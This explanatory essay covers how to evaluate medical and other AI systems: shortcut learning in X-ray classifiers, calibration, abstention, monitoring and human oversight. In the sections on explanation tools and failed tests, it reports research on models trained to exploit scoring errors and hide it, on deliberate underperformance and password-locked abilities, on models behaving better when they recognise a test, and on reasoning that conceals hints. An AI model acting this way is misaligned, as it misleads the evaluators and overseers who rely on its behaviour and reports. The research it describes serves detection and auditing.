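Suppose the vendor's photographs came from an eye hospital, where most patients were ill, and a screening van, where few were. The hospital's camera leaves a small notch in the black border of each picture, but the van's doesn't. A classifier could score well by referring everyone whose photograph has a notch. The notch is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the data but isn't a sound reason for it. The clinic's camera leaves no notch, so this classifier wouldn't refer any of the clinic's sick patients.

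Another classifier might detect bleeding and give the same answers on the vendor's photographs, so the vendor's test can't distinguish it from the notch classifier. Getting those answers right is a reason to expect the bleeding classifier to keep working, because the disease causes bleeding wherever the patient lives. We have reason to expect the same of the notch classifier only while sick patients keep coming from the hospital with that camera.

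### A network that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut of this kind in real images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Labels taken from radiologists' reports showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

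A neural network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Within each hospital, it distinguished sick patients from healthy ones about as well as a network trained at that hospital alone, with an AUROC of 0.805 versus 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 versus 0.750 at NIH. Its high overall score came largely from rating Mount Sinai's patients as more likely to be sick than NIH's.

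A program that ignores the picture and ranks patients only by hospital shows how much that is worth. About 92% of the test X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, against about 20% of those without it. The program's AUROC is one half plus half the difference between these shares:

*0.5 + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86*

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The network trained with pneumonia in 5% of patients at both hospitals scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. The network trained with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH scored 0.899 on the hospitals' own X-rays but 0.641 on Indiana's, so a developer who tested only on X-rays from the original hospitals would have chosen the network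 that did worse in Indiana.

To find the cue, the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Maps of the regions that influenced its predictions highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left and right. Covering the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided each X-ray into 49 regions, about 36 of them in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

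A developer can't avoid this by staying within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

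Some of the study's numbers are uncertain. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and Mount Sinai's labels were looser because they counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. The combined network scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, so pooling the data may have helped with new patients even though it inflated the main score.

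### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

During the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections would then give away the answer. To find out what such models had learned, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt them and tested them on other hospitals' X-rays. (A journal published the study in 2021.)

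DeGrave and colleagues built one of their datasets in the usual way, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 older X-rays from NIH. The other dataset looked safer because all its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same dataset. When each model was tested on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the models lost about half of their advantage over chance.

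The researchers considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the networks' complexity didn't explain it. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently, but the drop remained when the researchers counted as positive only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged to show signs of COVID-19.

The researchers first looked for cues with saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it affected the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained other networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. These networks altered the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but also altered the markers and the edges.

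Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. In one example, they took an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 and replaced its marker with one from a COVID-19 patient's X-ray. The model's estimate that the patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Only 4 of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size raised it more. This is better evidence than the maps because only the marker changed.

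Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers audited hundreds of models and found that changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the design. They advise every hospital in such a study to contribute both positive and negative cases. Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to a single image property, such as sharpness. If one can separate positive cases from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular public COVID-19 dataset, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

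### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

An external test exposed the shortcuts in both studies, but it can miss a cue that is present everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues warn that networks can read a patient's sex from a chest X-ray at any hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both the old and the new data, a model can use sex to score better on the external test too. Networks can also read sex from retinal photographs. In 2018, one trained by Poplin and colleagues at Google did so with an AUROC of 0.97, although eye doctors hadn't known that a photograph showed it.

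Zech and colleagues give a worse example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that detects tubes could do well on archived X-rays from every hospital. In an emergency department, it would miss the patients who most need it, because they haven't been treated yet and have no tube.

### Are good results enough?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have always worked without fully understanding their treatments. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors trust a drug because trials show that patients do better on it, and London thinks they should judge AI systems in a similar way. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops this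 comparison and quotes his description of medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque".

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) make the related argument that regulators can check a system's outputs even where explaining them would be impossible or far too expensive. They add that a poor explanation can do harm, because people may accept wrong advice when it comes with reasons. They don't want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, though, and would still require explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit large.

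Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, compare AI systems to surgeons. Institutions let a surgeon operate without having a theory of her brain. They check her competence, limit her role, watch her results and can withdraw her permission. Konrad and colleagues would treat each use of an AI system the same way, with a named person or body responsible for it and a route of appeal for the people it affects.

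Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, took the opposite view in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions developers should build models that people can read, instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box on every case would amount to the black box itself, so a simpler one must be wrong on some cases. She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate, at least on tables of meaningful facts such as criminal records. Konrad and colleagues cite supporting evidence that COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, did no better than a model with two inputs. It is less clear that readable models can match neural networks on photographs.

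Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a readable model had revealed a rule that was unsafe for deciding whom to treat at home. In the 1990s, researchers had used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One program produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk. This was true in the records, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A test on held-out records would have confirmed the rule, since the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too. Neural networks had the best scores, but the researchers decided against using them on patients because the networks might have learned similar rules that nobody could see.

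London would not have accepted those networks either. He wants evidence that patients do better, which is a much higher standard than a good score on old records. The real disagreement is about cases unlike any in the tests. Let *s* be the share of future cases that are unlike anything tested, and *e* the error rate on the rest. If the system might get every unfamiliar case wrong, its overall error rate could be as high as:

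*(1 − s)e + s*

With *e* at 0.1% and *s* at 1%, that is about 1.1%. More tests on familiar cases could remove at most 0.1 percentage points. Lowering the rest requires testing the unfamiliar cases or having a reason to think the system will handle them, and knowing how the system works can provide such a reason.

How much the remaining 1% matters depends on the harm an error could do. An office where staff read every draft letter can accept it, but a hospital can't if the system sets insulin doses and a wrong dose could kill someone.

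The comparison with drugs is also stronger for some systems than for others. A drug's effects usually carry over from New York to Indiana because bodies work in much the same way in both places, but accuracy that depends on one hospital's metal tokens doesn't carry over. Some side effects of drugs also appear only after approval, so doctors and regulators keep watching for them. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which the documents for only 62 of 692 approved AI medical devices (9.0%) included a prospective study done after release. Relying on results instead of explanations requires that follow-up, so the argument for doing so is weaker for most devices now on sale than it is in principle.

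The retinal clinic should give more weight to good results on its own patients than to an explanation of the classifier, because it can test the classifier on most of the kinds of cases it will see. It should still check whether the classifier relies on shortcuts, because these may fail when the clinic eventually buys a new camera.

### What explanation tools can show

The National Academies say developers must check for shortcuts, using both tools that show which parts of an input mattered and tests that alter irrelevant parts, such as the background. They add that both approaches need to improve.

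Saliency maps can look convincing without showing anything about the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and drawing the maps again. With some popular methods, the new maps looked much like the old ones, so they mostly traced edges in the picture. Other methods passed the test. Even a sound map shows which pixels matter, but not why. If it highlights a blood vessel in a retinal photograph, the classifier may be responding to bleeding or to how sharp the photograph is.

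A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal values to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. A probe might show that the retinal classifier's internal values reveal the camera model, but it wouldn't show that the output depends on the camera. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2026 medical study by Basu and colleagues that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard from a language model's internal values and how well the model's outputs dealt with it.

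Other methods try to follow a model's calculation. Researchers break its internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to a single idea, and trace how these features affect one another. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this while the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the rough size of the answer and others worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation was instead the school method of carrying the one. Researchers can test the traced calculation by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

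A language model's written reasoning is easy to read but often leaves out the real cause of an answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models can use a hint without writing anything down, so this test may understate how much written reasoning reveals on harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that year that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. If a model writes that it is cheating, it probably is, but if it doesn't mention cheating, that is only weak evidence that it isn't.

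In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a fault planted in a language model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

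Marks and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could measure whether the audit worked, which is impossible with an ordinary model. But they tested only one model, the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described the errors. An audit of a commercial model that finds no problems is much weaker evidence that the model has none.

Developers now include such evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, also combines tests of behaviour with studies of the model's internal values. OpenAI has relied more on its models'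 written reasoning, and its 2025 card for GPT-5 reported signs of deception in 2.1% of responses, against 4.8% for the older o3. In these cards, developers still justify release mainly by how the models behaved in tests, and the other evidence helps readers judge how far to trust those tests.

### Confidence and calibration

A system that nobody can explain may still be safe to use if it gives a reliable warning when it is likely to be wrong. Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. The probabilities are calibrated if, for every value of *p*:

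*P(the answer is right, given a stated probability of p) = p*

If the retinal classifier is well calibrated, about 160 of every 200 patients it gives an 80% chance of disease will have it. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. If a tenth of patients are ill, a program that gave everyone a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help the nurse choose whom to refer.

Calibration can also disappear when a system moves. Odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. If only the prevalence changes, from π to π′, the correct odds for each patient are:

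*new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]*

With the earlier prevalences of 10% at the first clinic and 1% at the second, the classifier's odds are 11 times too high at the second. When it gives a patient there a 50% chance, the actual chance is about 8%. Zech and colleagues saw this kind of failure between hospitals. When they compared predicted with actual risk, they found slopes from 0.047 to 10.4, where 1 is ideal.

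The second clinic can correct this with its own graded photographs. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the cases the system is used on.

### Inputs the system has never met

Calibration describes a group of cases, so it is little help with a photograph unlike any in that group. Given a picture of the nurse's thumb, the classifier might output a 99% chance of health. Developers therefore add a detector that compares new inputs with the training data and flags any that differ too much.

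These detectors usually compare a network's internal values. The National Academies explain that this can fail because a network learns only the features its task requires. If the retinal classifier learned to measure only red spots, a retina with a pale tumour and no red spots would have the same internal values as a healthy one, so the detector would not flag it. Training on more varied images helps, but it can't guarantee that the network has learned to represent every kind of difference.

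Testers can measure a detector on strange inputs kept out of its training. They might find that it catches 95% of them and gives a false alarm on 5% of ordinary photographs. If the clinic takes 2,000 photographs and 20 are strange, the detector should flag 19 of those and 99 ordinary ones, a total of 118 that the clinic can probably check. But the 95% applies to future photographs only if they are strange in similar ways to the ones in the test, and the National Academies say nobody can check this before release.

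A detector that checks whether a system is within its operating conditions can also make mistakes. For example, a car that may drive itself only in clear weather needs a way to recognise fog. If it uses a learned vision system for this, that system's errors can let the car drive itself in fog or keep it from driving itself in clear weather.

### When to decline to answer

Abstention means that a system declines to answer or passes a case to a person. When a system should abstain depends on how serious an error would be, but many benchmarks don't account for this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses points by guessing. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that this scoring is one reason language models make things up.

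They proposed that the question state a threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. "I don't know" still scores zero. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

The expected score is zero when *p* equals *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. With 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. With 70% confidence, it is −0.2, so the model shouldn't. The penalty rises to 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 points at 0.99.

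The clinic can use the rule in reverse. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. That assumes that abstaining costs nothing, but a human grader takes time. If a wrong answer costs *c* and passing on a case costs *r*, the classifier should answer when its confidence is above:

*(c − r)/(1 + c)*

With *c* at 19 and *r* at 1, the threshold falls to 90%. In practice, a missed case is worse than a needless referral, so the clinic would set a separate threshold for each answer. The rule also fails if the stated confidence is wrong. If a model's stated confidence is 80% but it is right only 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer when each error loses 3 points.

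The scoring rule can change which model looks better. OpenAI reported results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better. But if a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 points and a declined question scores 0, o4-mini scores −201 on 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −56. Both scores are lower than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

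In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that deducts one point for each error. Gemini 3 Pro led at the time, answering about 53% of questions correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. Its successor in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lowered that share to about 50%. The questions in such tests are deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to everyday requests. Still, a clinic couldn't rely on either model to decline when it lacks the answer. GPT-5.2 had the same weakness in the medical test described earlier, where it usually gave a wrong diagnosis instead of answering "I don't know".

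### Known and unknown hazards

Car makers have a standard for systems that cause harm without breaking down. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a function wasn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The retinal clinic could do the same:

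| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Slightly dark photographs, which the classifier handled well in tests | A new brand of eye drops that turns out to make no difference |
| Hazardous | Thick cataracts that hide bleeding | An artificial lens whose reflection covers the diseased part of the retina |

The developer has to reduce both kinds of hazard until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, it can improve the system or restrict its use, for example by sending every patient with thick cataracts to a human grader. It has to look for unknown hazards by running long trials in realistic conditions, testing unusual combinations of circumstances and collecting reports from users. Each discovery lengthens the list of known hazards, so a long list can be a sign of careful work.

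Statistics gives a rough idea of how much is still unknown. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. If *n* is the number of cases so far and *N₁* is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, the share of future cases that will belong to a new type is about:

*N₁/n*

Suppose staff sort the oddities in 2,000 photographs into types, and six types have occurred exactly once. About 0.3% of future photographs, or three in the next 1,000, should show a type not seen before. This estimate assumes that the photographs keep coming from the same source, and it depends on how finely the staff divide the types. It does not measure how dangerous the new types will be.

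### What a failed test shows

Developers also test whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. A model that succeeds in the test has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed with different prompts, different tools or more attempts.

Test results can depend heavily on how many attempts a system gets. An agent with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt will fail a single trial 98% of the time, but it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Better tools and prompts can also reveal abilities that a test missed. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that many such improvements raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, although most cost very little by comparison.

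A model may also do badly on purpose. Konrad and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which van der Weij and colleagues prompted or trained language models to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on other tests. That same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. Failure after such training is therefore better evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure under prompting alone.

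A report of a failed test should give the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training. If someone later releases better tools for the same model, the developer has to run the test again.

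## People, workflow and change over time

Earlier sections treated the retinal classifier as a program that receives a photograph and returns an answer. In a clinic, a nurse has to take the photograph, an internet connection may have to carry it, and the patient has to get to the specialist. The manager therefore needs evidence about how the classifier works in combination with the people and procedures around it. She also needs to know whether that evidence will still hold in a year.

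### Screening in eleven Thai clinics

When Google tested a retinal classifier in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take ten weeks. The classifier was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months, watching nurses use the system and interviewing them to learn how it worked in practice.

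According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the classifier rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and they lost time trying to retake them. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system ran on remote computers. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours.

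A classifier should reject photographs it can't grade, but someone then has to deal with those patients. Suppose the retinal clinic's classifier rejects a fifth of its photographs, and the nurse takes one of each eye. Between 20% and 40% of patients will have at least one photograph rejected, depending on how often both are rejected for the same patient. If the clinic refers them all, it will refer 200 to 400 of every 1,000 patients to a specialist who has 120 appointments. An accuracy figure for the accepted photographs wouldn't reveal this problem.

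The researchers reduced the problem without changing the classifier. They changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a needless journey. The system also let nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

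A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), followed 7,651 patients. The classifier was 94.7% accurate, compared with 93.5% for the retinal specialists who read the same images. Because the specialists read every image as a safety measure, the study is weaker evidence for a clinic where no specialist does. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, described slow connections and trouble with cameras and operators as problems that still had no validated solution.

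Image quality is also a problem outside Thailand. In a Temple University study in the United States, reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary-care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs at the primary-care sites, while the specialty clinics used a trained photographer. Other differences between the sites may have contributed to the gap, but a buyer should still ask who took the photographs in the vendor's test.

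### Medical advice from a chatbot

With a language model, the user also decides what to tell the system and what to do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in a trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to imagine having the problem at home. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible.

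For each of ten scenarios, three doctors had agreed on the right course of action and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. Each group gave 600 responses.

The models did well when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but much of that performance disappeared when people used them:

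| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Participants in the control group, who didn't use a model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one, which implies that roughly 46% of the control group did so. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants chose it about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the two groups.

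Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

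Even when a model suggested the right condition, people often didn't choose it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of these were correct, only slightly more than the share for the models' unfiltered suggestions.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. In some cases, models scored above 80% on medical-exam benchmark questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and their results across scenarios were unrelated to real people's results.

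The participants weren't ill, and a frightened patient might describe her symptoms more carefully than they did, or less. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users would do better.

The same model can be more useful in a different workflow. In 2025, Korom and colleagues reported on a tool that used GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. The tool warned clinicians about possible mistakes without their having to ask it a question. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no significant difference in how many patients later reported feeling better. OpenAI took part in the study. The users were also trained clinicians, so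 the improvement can't be attributed to the workflow alone.

### What a randomised trial establishes

If one clinic buys a classifier and its patients do better than those of the clinic next door, the classifier may not be the reason, because the first clinic might also have better nurses. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody recorded. With *Y* for the outcome and *E* for the average, the estimated effect is:

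*E[Y | assigned to the system] − E[Y | assigned to usual practice]*

The estimate includes everything that follows from introducing the system, such as rejected photographs and nurses who ignore the output. It therefore applies to one outcome of one system in one workflow.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and selected the mammograms that needed two readers, while a single radiologist read the rest. Screening detected 29% more cancers in this group, but some of those might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and may include ones that the radiologists missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women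 with AI support and 1.76 without it. This is good evidence that the new procedure was no worse by that measure, though chance could explain the lower rate. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support reading them without radiologists.

The choice of outcome can reverse the conclusion, as it did in the trial of GPT-4 for maths practice by Bastani and colleagues (2025), described earlier. Ordinary access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on the later exam by 17%. The students didn't think they had learned less, so a survey would have missed the harm. The tutoring version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and had no significant effect on exam scores. A school could reasonably use these results to reject unrestricted access during practice, but the trial tested a 2023 model at one school in Turkey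 and didn't follow the students over several years.

A trial for the retinal clinic would probably have to assign whole clinics to the system, since nurses can't easily switch between two procedures from one patient to the next. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so their results aren't independent. With 20 clinics, 100 patients at each and a correlation of 0.02 between outcomes within a clinic, the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent ones.

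### Whether people catch the errors

Organisations often justify an unreliable system by saying that a person checks its output. This argument holds only if the person finds the errors. Over-reliance means that people accept output they should have rejected. It is more likely when the system is usually right and checking takes effort.

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

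Omissions are especially hard to catch. Williams and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to summarise 100 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. Only 10% of the summaries misreported information from the notes, but 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current ones, but reviewers of newer models' summaries face the same problem. A doctor can read a summary closely and not notice that it leaves out an allergy, because the allergy appears only in the original notes. If she reads all the notes to check, the summary saves her little time.

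A hospital can't tell how good its reviewers are by counting corrections. If doctors change only 1% of the summaries, the summaries may be excellent or the doctors may not be reading them. To find out, the hospital can take summaries that experts have already checked, add mistakes to some of them, and mix these into the doctors' ordinary work. The software restores the correct version as soon as a doctor signs off, so no patient is affected. The doctors should know that the hospital does this, but not which summaries contain the mistakes.

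Let *e* be the share of summaries with an error, *d* the share of those errors that doctors catch and fix, and *o* the share of correct summaries that doctors wrongly change. The error rate after review is:

*e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o*

If *e* is 5%, *d* is 60% and *o* is 1%, review reduces the error rate from 5% to about 3%. If *o* is 4% instead, the error rate after review is 5.8%, so the hospital would do better without that review. The hospital can measure both *d* and *o* by seeding correct summaries as well as faulty ones.

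The seeded errors should resemble the system's real errors, including omissions, and be about as rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A test in which every second summary is faulty would therefore overestimate the share of errors that doctors catch. However, rare errors make the test slow, because a precise estimate requires many of them. If doctors catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for *d* still runs from about 50% to 69%. Airports have used the same method for years, inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether security staff notice.

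### Drift, feedback and updates

Mukundan and colleagues include time periods and workflows in external validity, so a result from last year may not hold this year, even in the same clinic. The gradual form of this problem is called drift. The clinic's camera may slowly lose brightness, or its patients may become younger as doctors diagnose diabetes earlier. These are the types of shift described in an earlier section, but they happen without anyone being told.

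People's skills can drift too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied bowel examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain the fall. If doctors did lose skill, a hospital can't assume that when the system breaks down, they will perform as well as they did before it was introduced.

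Feedback occurs when a system's outputs affect the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients who may deteriorate, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 50 from deteriorating. The records then show 30 correct alerts instead of 50, so the model appears less accurate because the treatment worked. A model retrained on these records could classify such patients as low risk, the same mistake as in the asthma example in the previous section. The hospital needs to record what staff did after each alert, and may need a trial to estimate what would have happened without those actions.

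An update can change a tested AI system overnight. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, defines the deployed system as the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards. A change to any of these can make old test results irrelevant. Under this method, evaluators would record which configuration each piece of evidence applies to, when it expires and which components it depends on. If the clinic changed its camera, for example, it would need new evidence about accuracy and rejected photographs, but its evidence that staff can reach the hospital's booking system would still be valid. Nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

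### Monitoring the clinic

Monitoring has to combine quick signals with slower evidence about patients. For a clinic that screens 200 people a week, a plan might look like this:

| When | What the clinic records | What prompts an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Rejected photographs, referrals, delays, and the versions of the camera and classifier | A weekly count outside its expected range, or a version nobody approved |
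| After each specialist visit | Whether the patient attended, and what the specialist found | Too few correct referrals once most results are in |
| Every quarter | Human grades for a random tenth of patients marked "do not refer" | Six or more missed cases |
| At any time | Complaints, and patients who turn out to have disease that the classifier missed | A single case of serious harm |

If the classifier normally refers 18% of patients, the clinic should expect about 36 referrals a week. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 5.4. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound if weekly referrals fell below 20 or rose above 52, and would sound falsely about once in seven years.

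This alarm would catch a broken camera but could miss a dangerous loss of accuracy. Suppose a tenth of the patients are ill and the classifier's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. It would then miss 6 sick people a week instead of 2, but referrals would fall only from 36 to 32, which is well within the normal range.

The quarterly check is better at detecting this fall. The random tenth should contain an average of 2.6 missed cases per quarter before the fall and 7.8 after it. If six or more missed cases triggered an alarm, the clinic would have a false alarm in about 5% of quarters and about a 79% chance of detecting the fall within a full quarter. By then, the classifier would have sent home about 50 more sick patients than in a quarter before the fall. The clinic could detect the fall sooner by having people grade more photographs, especially those near the classifier's cut-off. *Performance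 of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a real check of this kind, which used a sample of about 1% of Aravind Eye Hospital's photographs to evaluate a classifier after deployment.

Early results can be misleading when others are still to come. Suppose a clinic's classifier refers 36 patients to a specialist in one week. A month later, 10 of them have seen the specialist, and 8 of those had the disease. The clinic shouldn't conclude that 80% of its referrals are right, because people with symptoms may have pressed for early appointments. It should group patients by the week of their screening, keep those without a result in a separate category, and wait until most results are in before judging the referrals. Patients who never attend should also have their own category, since counting them as healthy would make the classifier's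 referrals look worse than they are.

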